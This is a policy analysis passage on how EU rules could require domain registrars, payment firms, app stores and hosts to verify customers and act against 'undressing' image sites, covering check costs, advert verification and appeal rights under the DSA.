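How much checking an intermediary could afford would depend on how much it earns from each customer. A domain name costs about €12 a year. If an employee earning €30 an hour spent 15 minutes on each new customer, the check would cost €7.50, more than half the first year's price. Registrars could realistically afford manual checks only for suspicious cases and would have to automate the rest.

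The cost objection is weaker for the other large intermediaries. Payment companies already have to identify their customers under money-laundering rules, and app stores have to collect sellers' details under the DSA, so they would mainly have to find out what the customer sells. A host with a few employees might need a lighter duty, although hidden operators would then have a reason to choose small hosts.

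Shultz would also require platforms to accept adverts only from verified businesses based in the countries the adverts target. Verification would deal directly with the invented names on Facebook. The location requirement goes too far, because it would stop a Finnish shop from advertising in Portugal, which is part of the same single market.

Appeal rights are the weakest part of these proposals. The DSA's complaint and dispute procedures protect a developer whose app is removed from a large app store, but not the customer of an ordinary hosting provider. The DSA does not cover payment companies, although losing card payments can close a business faster than losing an app store listing.

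The EU could avoid much of this by separating identity checks from decisions about illegality. Intermediaries would verify who their business customers are, but an authority or court would decide whether a service breaks the ban. App stores, hosts and payment companies would then have to act on that decision within a fixed time, such as 48 hours. The operator could challenge the decision once, in court, and a successful appeal would bind every intermediary.

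Such a rule would still depend on authorities that some countries do not yet have. The law could allow a provisional decision within days, followed by a full hearing, for sites that openly promise to undress anyone. That would be much riskier for general image generators, because the authority first has to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.
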